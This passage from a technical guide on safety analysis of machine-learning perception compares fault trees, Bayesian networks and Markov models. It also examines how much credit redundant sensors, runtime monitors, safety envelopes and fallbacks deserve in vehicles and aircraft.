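*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a continuous-time Markov model of obstacle detection on slow freight trains without staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The model covers sensing, interpretation and transmission in both channels, and then the voter that compares them.

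If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses $0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$ of them. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a spell of degraded images occurs twice a day. One module would then fail dangerously 1.3 times in 10,000 hours. (They print a rate of 0.6 in 10,000, which does not match their own inputs.) Their limit is one failure in 10 million hours. With three modules that must all agree before the train treats the track as clear, the rate is

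$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 300 times better than the limit, but the Markov model contributes little to it. Sensor faults, voter faults and time don't significantly affect the result, and a small fault tree would give the same figure. The model's advantage is that it gave Gleirscher and colleagues a formula with the two channels' error rates as variables, so a developer can insert better figures later.

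The figure depends almost entirely on the independence of six channels. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module rely on the same parts of an image, and they assume that the three modules are independent because each has different training and software. If all six channels failed on one obstacle in 830,000, those failures alone would reach the limit. A train that met two obstacles a day would need more than 1,100 years to meet 830,000, so no trial could rule out such a failure rate. A more elaborate Markov model would not help with this, but a Bayesian network with a node for the type of obstacle would at least make the independence assumption explicit.

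### Choosing a model

For most systems, the analyst can begin with a fault tree and replace only the branches that don't fit. In the taxiing example, hardware failures can stay in the tree. Low sun, which affects both the camera and the pilot, needs a Bayesian network if other conditions influence it or act alongside it. A monitor that must work before glare begins needs a Markov model, as does any function that steers the aircraft by its own estimates. The analyst can then enter each smaller model's result in the tree as a single event, as long as nothing else in the tree shares its causes.

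| Model | Question it suits | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures are enough to cause the outcome, and how likely are they? | A probability for each basic event, and evidence that the events are independent | Multiplying average probabilities of events that share a cause |
| Bayesian network | How likely is the outcome when one condition affects several parts, and what would an intervention change? | Probabilities for each node under every combination of its causes, including rare ones such as fog at night, and reasons for each arrow | Leaving out a shared cause, treating a broad condition such as fog as uniform, or reading a correlation as an effect |
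| Markov model | Does the outcome depend on order, duration, recovery or feedback? | Counts of transitions and the time spent in each state, from continuous recordings in each condition | Treating a lasting error as a fresh draw at every step, or estimating rates without the total time in each state |

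## How much credit redundant sensors and models deserve

Suppose a car's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one encounter in a million in which both miss the same pedestrian, but this is right only if the lidar is no more likely than usual to miss a pedestrian the camera has missed. If the lidar misses 1% of those pedestrians instead of 0.1%, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters, ten times as often.

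### The common-cause factor

A simple correction uses a **common-cause factor** $\beta$, the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause that defeats both channels. If each channel fails with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, shared causes contribute $0.05 \times 0.001$, or 5 in 100,000, to the joint failure rate, and coincidence adds about 1 in a million. The total is about fifty times the claimed rate. The second channel makes failures about twenty times rarer instead of a thousand times.

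The first term also limits the benefit of further work. Adding a third channel with the same weakness lowers the joint rate by only about 2%. If both channels fail a tenth as often, joint failures become about ten times rarer, but they would become a hundred times rarer if the channels failed independently. Even the tenfold reduction depends on developers reducing the shared causes of failure as much as the others.

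The 5% is only an illustration. The factor for two neural networks depends on the networks and the conditions of use, so the analyst has to measure it.

### Why separately developed channels fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this in mathematical form. They consider all the programs that different teams might write to one specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that get input $x$ wrong. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

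$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x \theta(x)^2\,P(x) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average failure probability of one program and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often on average than independence predicts.

In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on 6 inputs in a million by the formula, about 145 times the rate expected if they failed independently. A majority vote among five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the programs failed independently.

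Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong on it.

The earlier example of hard signs shows the effect on a learned model. The component fails on 66.5% of the hard signs, which are 1% of the total, and on 0.67% of all signs. Suppose a second, separately trained component has the same failure probabilities, and the two fail independently within each kind of sign. Both then fail on the same 44% of hard signs ($0.665^2$), or 0.44% of all signs. The second component removes only a third of the failures, and the joint failure rate is about a hundred times the product of the two overall rates.

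Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels that engineers develop by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative value unlikely for software.

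Different kinds of sensors have a better chance of failing under different conditions. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night, and the camera fails in 19 of 10,000 encounters at night and 1 of 10,000 by day. Suppose also that the camera and lidar fail independently of each other within each condition. If the lidar has the same failure rates as the camera, they fail together 1.8 times in a million encounters. If the lidar's rates are reversed, they fail together only 0.19 times in a million. Each sensor fails once in 1,000 encounters on average in both cases, so the average failure rates aren't enough to tell which pair is safer.

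### Experiments with independently written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

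Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Results vary widely between pairs of programs. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on every one of those tests, so it would have been useless as a backup to the first. A third program, also from the other university, failed 260 times but never on the same test as the first. An average over many pairs, such as the one the Eckhardt and Lee formula gives, is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair.

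A shared mistake doesn't always produce joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. The mistake caused each program to fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same test only eight times. An analyst therefore needs counts of joint failures as well as a list of shared causes.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they studied and don't claim that multiple versions are useless. A recent repeat of their experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports both points. AI coding agents were given the same specification and produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many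 made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still helped. Over all possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. For 10,296 of those 11,844, success did not depend on diversity, because each group included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed individually. The worst groups failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members were wrong each time.

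### Models trained separately

Networks have even more ways to share weaknesses than programs do:

- **Training data.** If two teams train on the same public collection of images and it contains few faded signs, both networks will probably be weak on faded signs.
- **Labels.** If the people who labelled the images overlooked signs behind fences, both networks learn to ignore them. Testers who use labels from the same source will then count both misses as correct, so the joint failure won't appear in the results.
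- **Architecture.** If both networks shrink the image to the same size before processing it, a distant sign may vanish for both.
- **Weather.** If fog hides the sign from the camera, the image lacks the information that any network would need.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends varying the models' architecture, training data or random starting values, and describes such groups as combining models that make independent errors. "Independent" is too strong, because networks that differ only in their starting values are like programs drawn from a single population in the Eckhardt and Lee model, so they still fail together on hard inputs.

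Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often object detectors share errors. They drove a car through one town in a simulator and ran seven detectors on the 2,000 images from its central camera. For each pair of detectors, they calculated the fraction of objects both got right and the fraction both got wrong, counting both false detections and missed objects as errors. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these figures.

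| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of an average detector's errors that the other repeats | Joint errors compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 25.0% | 77% | At least 3.8 times |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 25.1% | 51% | At least 3.0 times |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% | At least 1.8 times |

Even in the best pair, over a third of the errors are common to both detectors, far more than the 5% used earlier. At best, the second detector makes errors 2.8 times rarer. (The true figure is lower, because an actual system also needs a rule for choosing between the detectors when they disagree, and the rule will sometimes choose wrongly.)

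The best pair includes SSD, which had the lowest score of the five detectors Nagao and Machida scored individually. A team that picked the two highest scorers, RetinaNet and FCOS, would have had more joint errors. Using different networks also reduced joint errors more than using different viewpoints. One network on one camera got 19.4% of objects wrong. Running that network on five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart, left 9.7% that it got wrong from every viewpoint. Running five different networks on the central camera left 4.4% that all of them got wrong.

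The percentages are based on errors in single images from a simulation, with a distant parked car weighted the same as a pedestrian just ahead, so they should not go into a fault tree for a real vehicle. But the ranking of the pairs fits the theory, since detectors of similar design share the most errors.

### Can independent sensors reduce the test data needed?

The driver-assistance company Mobileye argued in a 2017 safety paper that independent sensing subsystems greatly reduce the data needed for validation. If a car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million, demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence takes about 300 million encounters without a miss. If two subsystems fail independently, each may miss up to one in 10,000, which takes only about 30,000 encounters to show. Testers can use the same encounters for both subsystems.

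The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the subsystems failing independently. With a common-cause factor of 5%, they would fail together in about 5 of every million encounters, which is 500 times the limit. A sample of 30,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because it would probably contain no joint failure.

Testing the assumption takes as many encounters as the direct test. To confirm that the second subsystem misses only one in 10,000 of the pedestrians the first one misses, the testers would need about 30,000 misses by the first. If the first subsystem misses one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, collecting those misses takes 300 million encounters.

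In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) accept that using diverse versions of a program improves reliability, but say that how much it does so in a particular system is hard to establish because the versions can't be assumed to fail independently. Different sensors probably share fewer weaknesses than different programs do, but how many they share still has to be measured. Werling and colleagues, whose three-sensor example also depends on independence, advise keeping a condition in the analysis if it affects several sensors, even if it affects each one only weakly.

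Testers can support a more modest claim after seeing the first subsystem fail about 60 times. If the second subsystem worked each time, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 5% of such cases. This justifies assuming that both fail together at most one-twentieth as often as the first fails. If the first subsystem misses one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 60 failures takes about 60,000 encounters.

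### Voting rules

Redundancy can reduce missed objects or false detections, but a simple rule for two channels can't reduce both. The system can report an object if either channel finds one, which reduces misses, or only if both do, which reduces false detections. The table assumes that each channel misses 1% of objects and makes a false detection in 1% of empty scenes. The last two columns also assume that a third of each channel's errors come from causes that affect every channel.

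| Rule | Misses, independent | False objects, independent | Misses, a third shared | False objects, a third shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.34% | 1.66% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.66% | 0.34% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 0.35% |

Requiring both channels to agree makes false signs rarer but nearly doubles the misses. An analyst who credits the same pair of channels with reducing both errors is therefore wrong, unless the system uses a different rule for each function. For example, it could alert the crew if either channel finds a sign but brake automatically only if both do. The analyst could then credit the pair with fewer misses in the worksheet's "missing alert" row and with fewer false signs in the "unnecessary braking" row.

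A system can also treat disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected if its two programs differed by too much for too long. This works if stopping or disconnecting is safe and the wrong outputs differ. A program that calculates a number can be wrong in many ways, so two wrong results will often disagree. But two detectors that miss a sign both output "no sign", so they appear to agree that the taxiway is clear.

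### Fusion

In voting, each channel reaches its own decision, and the system then compares the decisions. **Fusion** instead combines the channels' data or estimates into one result, from which the system decides. Fusion can find objects that neither sensor would find alone, because two weak signals may add up to a clear one, but it can let one wrong channel override a right one.

Nagao and Machida mention a method that averages the bounding boxes of several detectors, weighting each box by its confidence. Suppose a car combines distances this way. The lidar correctly places a pedestrian 15 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.3, while the camera places her at 30 metres with a confidence of 0.9. The weighted average is about 26 metres, so the car may brake too late even though the lidar was right. If each channel could trigger braking separately, the lidar's estimate would have been enough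 to do so.

The analyst should treat a fused detector as a single component with its own failure probability, because an AND gate between "camera misses" and "lidar misses" would assume that one working sensor is enough, which fusion doesn't guarantee. Testers can check how much the detector depends on each sensor by replaying recordings with one sensor's data removed or falsified and counting how often its output becomes wrong.

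### Evidence for a claim of credit

The main evidence to ask for is a count of joint failures on the same encounters, split by condition. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Encounters | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90,000 | 90 | 90 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Low sun | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fog | 5,000 | 110 | 105 | 46 | 2.3 |
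| All | 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 0.6 |

Adding the lidar makes failures six times rarer overall than with the camera alone, but only 2.4 times rarer in fog, where nearly all the joint failures happen. The 46 joint failures in fog are also twenty times the number expected if the two sensors failed independently at their fog failure rates. Splitting the data by weather therefore does not remove the dependence, because fog varies in density.

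In clear weather, the lidar appears to make failures thirty times rarer, since only 3 of 90 failures were joint. With so few joint failures, their true share could be as high as 8.4% at 95% confidence, so the analyst should claim only a factor of twelve.

The analyst should also check how the testers counted:

- **Whole encounters.** Suppose one sign detector misses the first seven of twelve images and another misses the last seven. They share only two misses, but neither confirms the sign on its own. (If the system combined their reports on each image before the confirmation step, it would have ten positive reports and would confirm the sign.)
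- **Separate error types.** A total that mixes missed and false objects doesn't show which rows of the worksheet can claim the credit.
- **Separate labels.** People who did not label either network's training data should decide what was really in the scene.
- **Combined conditions.** In an illustration by Werling and colleagues with simulated data, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time missed an effect that depended on an obstacle's angle and the car's speed together. Another 96 runs, covering all combinations of four factors, found it.
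- **Current versions.** Retraining either network can change which errors they share, so the old counts no longer apply.

A single summary score can mislead. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For the two channels with a common-cause factor of 5%, this measure is 95%, even though joint failures are fifty times as frequent as they would be under independence.

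Without counts of joint failures, the analyst may still be able to limit how often both channels fail together. For a system with one software channel and one made only of hardware, *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper bound on joint failures from the software's overall failure probability and the way the hardware's failure probability varies. The simplest such bound assumes that all of one channel's failures occur in the condition where the other is weakest. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a simple radar channel fails in one of 50 encounters in its worst condition, both fail in at most one of 50,000 encounters, provided that nothing else links their failures within that condition. If the analyst doesn't know how either channel's failure probability varies, the fault tree should treat the two as one channel.

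## How much credit monitors, safety envelopes and fallback functions deserve

Runtime monitors, safety envelopes and fallback functions each do less than a redundant channel, which repeats the detector's whole job, so engineers can often make them simpler and check them more thoroughly. A monitor looks for errors, an envelope limits what the system can do whether or not an error has been found, and a fallback takes over once the monitor has rejected the detector.

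Product names often don't distinguish between monitors, safety envelopes and fallback functions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, found such mechanisms under names like "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer". The analyst has to find out what the device does, because one that only detects problems, or only provides a fallback, can't prevent harm by itself.

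### Simplex and runtime assurance

Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, combines the three. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by, and a piece of decision logic switches between them. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name runtime assurance. It works in a cycle:

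1. An input manager collects the sensor data and checks that they are usable.
2. The complex function, which may contain a learned model, computes a command. Nobody assumes that the command is right.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with a boundary that the engineers fixed beforehand.
4. If the aircraft is inside the boundary, a switch passes on the complex function's command. Otherwise it passes on the command of a recovery function.
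5. The recovery function keeps control until the aircraft is back inside the boundary by some margin. Without the margin, control could flicker between the two.

The developers need strong evidence for every part except the complex function.

The switching condition is the hard part of the design. Switching when the aircraft becomes unsafe is too late. The monitor has to switch while the recovery function can still keep the aircraft safe, whatever the complex function commands before the next check. Suppose a learned function taxis the aircraft by itself, and the recovery function brakes to a standstill. The monitor should switch when

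$$D \le v\,\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

where $D$ is the distance to the restricted area according to the airport map, $v$ the speed, $\Delta$ the time until the brakes act, $a$ the braking and $e$ the largest position error. (This ignores any acceleration during $\Delta$.) With $\Delta$ at 0.6 seconds, $a$ at 3 m/s² and $e$ at 5 metres, an aircraft moving at 30 knots has to start braking 54 metres before the restricted area. At 10 knots, 12.5 metres is enough. An aircraft that approaches at 30 knots and plans to brake hard at the last moment will trigger the switch needlessly.

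Everything in this condition comes from sources other than the camera, which is much harder to arrange for the sign detector itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that a traditional monitor needs another way to observe the same facts, and that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Most monitors for perception therefore estimate whether an output is likely to be wrong, and no fixed boundary guarantees that they switch in time. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, lists runtime assurance as a strategy for reducing risk but calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

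### The risk that remains

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous errors, $d$ the share of them that the monitor detects in time, and $f$ the probability that the fallback then fails to prevent the harm. Let $s$ be the rate of needless switches and $h$ the probability that one of them causes harm. The remaining rate of harm is

$$R = \lambda(1-d) + \lambda\,d\,f + s\,h$$

Coverage $c$ requires both the monitor and the fallback to succeed, so $c = d(1-f)$ and the first two terms add up to $\lambda(1-c)$. If testers measured coverage by counting the accidents that the monitor and fallback prevented together, adding the fallback's failures again would count them twice.

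Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error on 1 demand in 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of these errors, and the fallback fails once in 50 uses. The monitor also switches to the fallback needlessly on 1 demand in 100, and 1 in 10,000 of those switches causes harm. Per 100,000 demands, undetected errors cause 5 cases of harm, fallback failures 1.9 and needless switches 0.1, for a total of 7. If the monitor switched needlessly on 1 demand in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of those switches caused harm, needless switches would cause 10 cases and become the largest source of harm.

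The harms may also differ in kind. A missed pedestrian and a rear-end collision belong in different severity classes, so the analyst should keep the terms in separate rows and add only terms in the same class.

### Which errors count towards coverage

A monitor can detect nearly all wrong outputs and still barely improve safety. In the earlier example, 1% of signs are hard to detect. Misses on those signs make up 6% of all missed images but cause more than 99% of the failures to confirm a sign. A monitor that catches every miss on an ordinary sign and none on a hard one would therefore catch 94% of the wrong outputs but prevent fewer than 1% of the failures.

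How quickly a monitor reacts matters just as much. At 30 knots, the crew needs the alert at least 66 metres before the sign to stop in front of it. A monitor that waits for 1.5 seconds of overexposed images, starting at 85 metres, rejects the detector when the aircraft is 62 metres away. It detects every such error, but too late for the crew to stop.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. **Safety gain** is the hazard that the monitor removes, **residual hazard** is the hazard that remains compared with perfect perception, and **availability cost** is the loss of useful operation. The share of the hazard that the monitor removes is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard.

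One test used a simulated car that brakes for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Its monitor checked the image contrast and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly to be plausible, and any alarm stopped the car. Another test used a drone that has to choose an emergency landing place. Its monitor examined each candidate more closely, and if it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was.

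| System and what counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share of hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: an image with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Car: a collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Drone: an unsafe candidate | 0.805 | 0.195 | 80.5% | Not measured |
| Drone: the danger of the place finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% | Not measured |

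The monitors did much better on single outputs than on outcomes. The estimate that the car's monitor prevents 50% of collisions also rests on very few accidents. About 8 of the 53 simulated drives ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented about 4 of those, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 84%. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it is.

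The car's availability fell sharply because a single alarm ended the drive. Each drive lasted 220 images, but if a monitor wrongly rejects 6.5% of images at random, its first false alarm comes after about 15 images on average. For the drone, wrongly rejecting a safe landing site was itself dangerous, because there might be no other.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* later used the same measures for a driving monitor. Dario and colleagues applied them to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combined three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft is within the approach path the system was built for. The second looks for images whose brightness, saturation or texture is unusual compared with the training images. The third looks for activity inside the network that is unlike the activity seen in correct detections.

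The network got about 20% of the 2,212 test images wrong under a strict standard for runway position. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors but reduced availability by 0.31. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss is too high for safety-critical use.

The coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the monitor inside the network clearly did better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. Some of the other rejections were justified because the aircraft was outside the approach path. The car's monitor rejected 25% of images and caught 76% of the errors. An analyst can compare any supplier's coverage figure with chance in this way if the supplier also states what share of inputs the monitor rejects.

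A monitor can achieve high error coverage by rejecting almost every input, which effectively turns the system off. When Dario and colleagues added light noise to the images, the monitor for unusual images caught every error but rejected 99.8% of the images.

### A plausibility check for driving

A monitor may cover one kind of error well and another hardly at all. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple monitor with two parts. The sensor check divides the area around the car into a grid, marks the cells where a lidar has measured an obstacle, and compares them with the objects the perception system reports. The plausibility check tests whether each object's reported movement is physically possible, given limits on acceleration and turning.

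They took a list of true objects from a driving simulator, inserted errors and counted how many the monitor found:

| Inserted error | Sensor check | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error | Finds over 90% of errors above 0.7 m | Cannot find it |
| Brief position error | Similar, but about 90% where objects hide one another | Finds over 95% of errors above 0.4 m if they are infrequent |
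| Lasting speed error | Cannot find it | Reliable only above 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Cannot find it | Reliable above 2 m/s |

The plausibility check detects sudden jumps, so it is less effective against errors that persist. Trackers and confirmation steps already absorb many brief errors, so lasting errors are the main danger. Buerkle and colleagues treat speed errors of about 3 m/s as typically critical, so the monitor misses many lasting speed errors that matter. A person walks at about 1.4 m/s, so a system that mistook a walking pedestrian for a stationary one, as the test vehicle in Tempe repeatedly did, would make a speed error below either threshold.

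The sensor check is reliable only when an error places an object too far away. That limitation is acceptable when the hazard is a missed braking point, because an object that seems too close makes the car drive more cautiously, but the check gives no protection against needless braking.

Both checks are fast enough, each taking under 20 milliseconds on a modest processor, although the plausibility check may need a second time step to detect an error. The percentages apply to the errors that Buerkle and colleagues chose to insert. A real network produces a different mix of errors, so an analyst who wants a coverage figure has to weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

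The choice of inputs also limits a monitor's coverage. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that receives the same inputs as the component and predicts how risky the component's output is. If fog hides a sign, the monitor has to detect the danger from the fog alone.

### Coverage changes when the model changes

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on 1 demand in 1,000 and its monitor catches 95% of these errors, leaving 5 undetected errors per 100,000 demands. The developers then retrain the model, which cuts its dangerous error rate to 2 in 10,000, but the monitor catches only 70% of the new model's errors. That leaves 6 undetected errors per 100,000 demands, so the system is slightly worse even though the model makes one-fifth as many dangerous errors.

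| Per 100,000 demands | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the monitor covers | 95 | 14 |
| Errors that it doesn't cover | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Retraining removed mostly errors that the monitor was already handling. A fall in coverage is harmless by itself. If the new model had made 4 uncovered errors instead of 6, the system would have become safer despite the lower percentage. The system gets worse only when the number of uncovered errors rises. Retraining can cause this by introducing errors that the old model did not make.

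Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed the effect in simulation. They trained a neural network to drive a car through a city. A separate monitor with no learned parts used a lidar to look for obstacles and triggered emergency braking. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. They first recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed the drives that ended in a crash. In the replays, they enabled emergency braking for the last two seconds, so that the monitor faced exactly the same hazard.

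These are the results for the second and fifth versions, with twice the usual number of other vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed less often on its own but more often with the monitor, and the same was true in the other three traffic settings. Averaged over all four, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An analyst who reused the second version's coverage would have predicted 0.107. The monitor still helped every version, and the car was safer with the fifth version than with the first.

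The car was very immature, crashing about once every two to three kilometres even with the best network, and the study covers one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. That possibility is enough to rule out the popular shortcut of measuring a monitor's coverage once and multiplying it by the error rate of each new model. Developers have to test the model and monitor together after every retraining.

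The study also understates the monitor's drawbacks. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, which at ten steps a second means one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Terrosi and colleagues deliberately prevented these alarms from braking the car, so none could cause a crash.

### The collision-avoidance hybrid

Coverage can be complete if the developers know in advance exactly where the network is wrong. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses advice such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict" from a large table indexed by the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

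The ACAS Xu networks reproduce the original lookup table imperfectly, and testing cannot settle whether the differences matter. *Reluplex* notes that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove the absence of faulty behaviour. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the network together with the aircraft's motion and found the compressed prototype unsafe.

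Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping part of the table as a fallback. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how the design works:

1. The developers divide the possible inputs into boxes, with edges at the values that index the table.
2. For each box, a verification tool works out every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere inside it and compares this with the table. A fast tool goes first, and two slower ones take the boxes it cannot decide.
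3. If the tools cannot prove agreement, the developers store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, a check module looks up the current input. If it falls in a stored box, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

The original study covered one part of the problem, with fixed speeds for both aircraft and zero time to closest approach, which gave 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, while the stored parts of the table took up 162 and 39 kilobytes.

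In the residual formula, $d$ is 1 for disagreements with the table, because the check module looks them up in a complete list. Needless switching does no harm, because the table also gives the right answer in any stored box where the network would have been right, and storing that box only uses memory. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) builds a certification argument on this design. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the table is the specification, so proving agreement with the table verifies the whole requirement.

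Christensen and colleagues extended the approach to simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. They checked the networks at every point of the table, about 2 million points for the horizontal system and 36 million for the vertical one, and stored the correct entry wherever a network was wrong. In the best configurations, the networks got at least 97% of the data right. Checking points is weaker than checking boxes in one respect, because a real aircraft's state usually falls between points. The guarantee covers those states only if the system rounds each input to a point in the table or someone verifies the network between points.

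The credit covers only one failure mode, in which the network disagrees with the table. The analyst still needs rows for wrong advice in the table itself, wrong sensor data and faults in the check module. The method also does not transfer to the sign detector, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible image.

### Recording the credit

A monitor lowers only the probability of harm, because an error it misses can still cause the full harm. A safety envelope may also lower the severity. If the envelope works, it limits the harm from every error, including those that nobody notices.

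| Mechanism | Severity | Probability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a fallback | Unchanged for errors that get past it | Falls in line with coverage | Dangerous errors handled in time, counted with the current model |
| Envelope | May fall if the worst realistic outcome inside it is milder | May also fall, by a separate calculation | Proof that the limit holds for any output of the model |
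| Fallback without a monitor | Unchanged | Unchanged | None, since it earns no credit |

If the fallback leads to a milder outcome, the analyst should split the row in two. With 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 demands and 95% coverage, one row records 95 cases with the milder end effect and the other records 5 with the original severity. Assigning the milder class to all 100 would hide the five most severe cases.

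A safety envelope justifies a lower severity only if it does not depend on the output it is meant to limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that keeps an automated car at a safe distance from other road users, limits errors in planning but not in perception. Buerkle and colleagues point out that it relies on the perception system for the position and speed of those road users. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the rules cannot keep the car at a safe distance from that pedestrian.

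A taxiing speed limit near restricted areas passes this test, since it uses the airport map and the aircraft's own speed. At 10 knots, the crew need about 18 metres to react and stop, so the detector has 13 seconds to find the sign instead of 1.2. This lowers the probability of a late alert, but doesn't help if the sign is too faded to detect. The limit is less certain to lower the severity class, because it does not apply to an oncoming aircraft. If that aircraft is moving at 30 knots, the closing speed drops only from 60 to 40 knots.

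The envelope can also fail, for example because the map is out of date. The analyst has to give this failure its own row with the original severity, and the envelope's developers have to meet the standard required for that severity. Otherwise the analyst has only moved the risk from the detector to the map.

### People as the fallback

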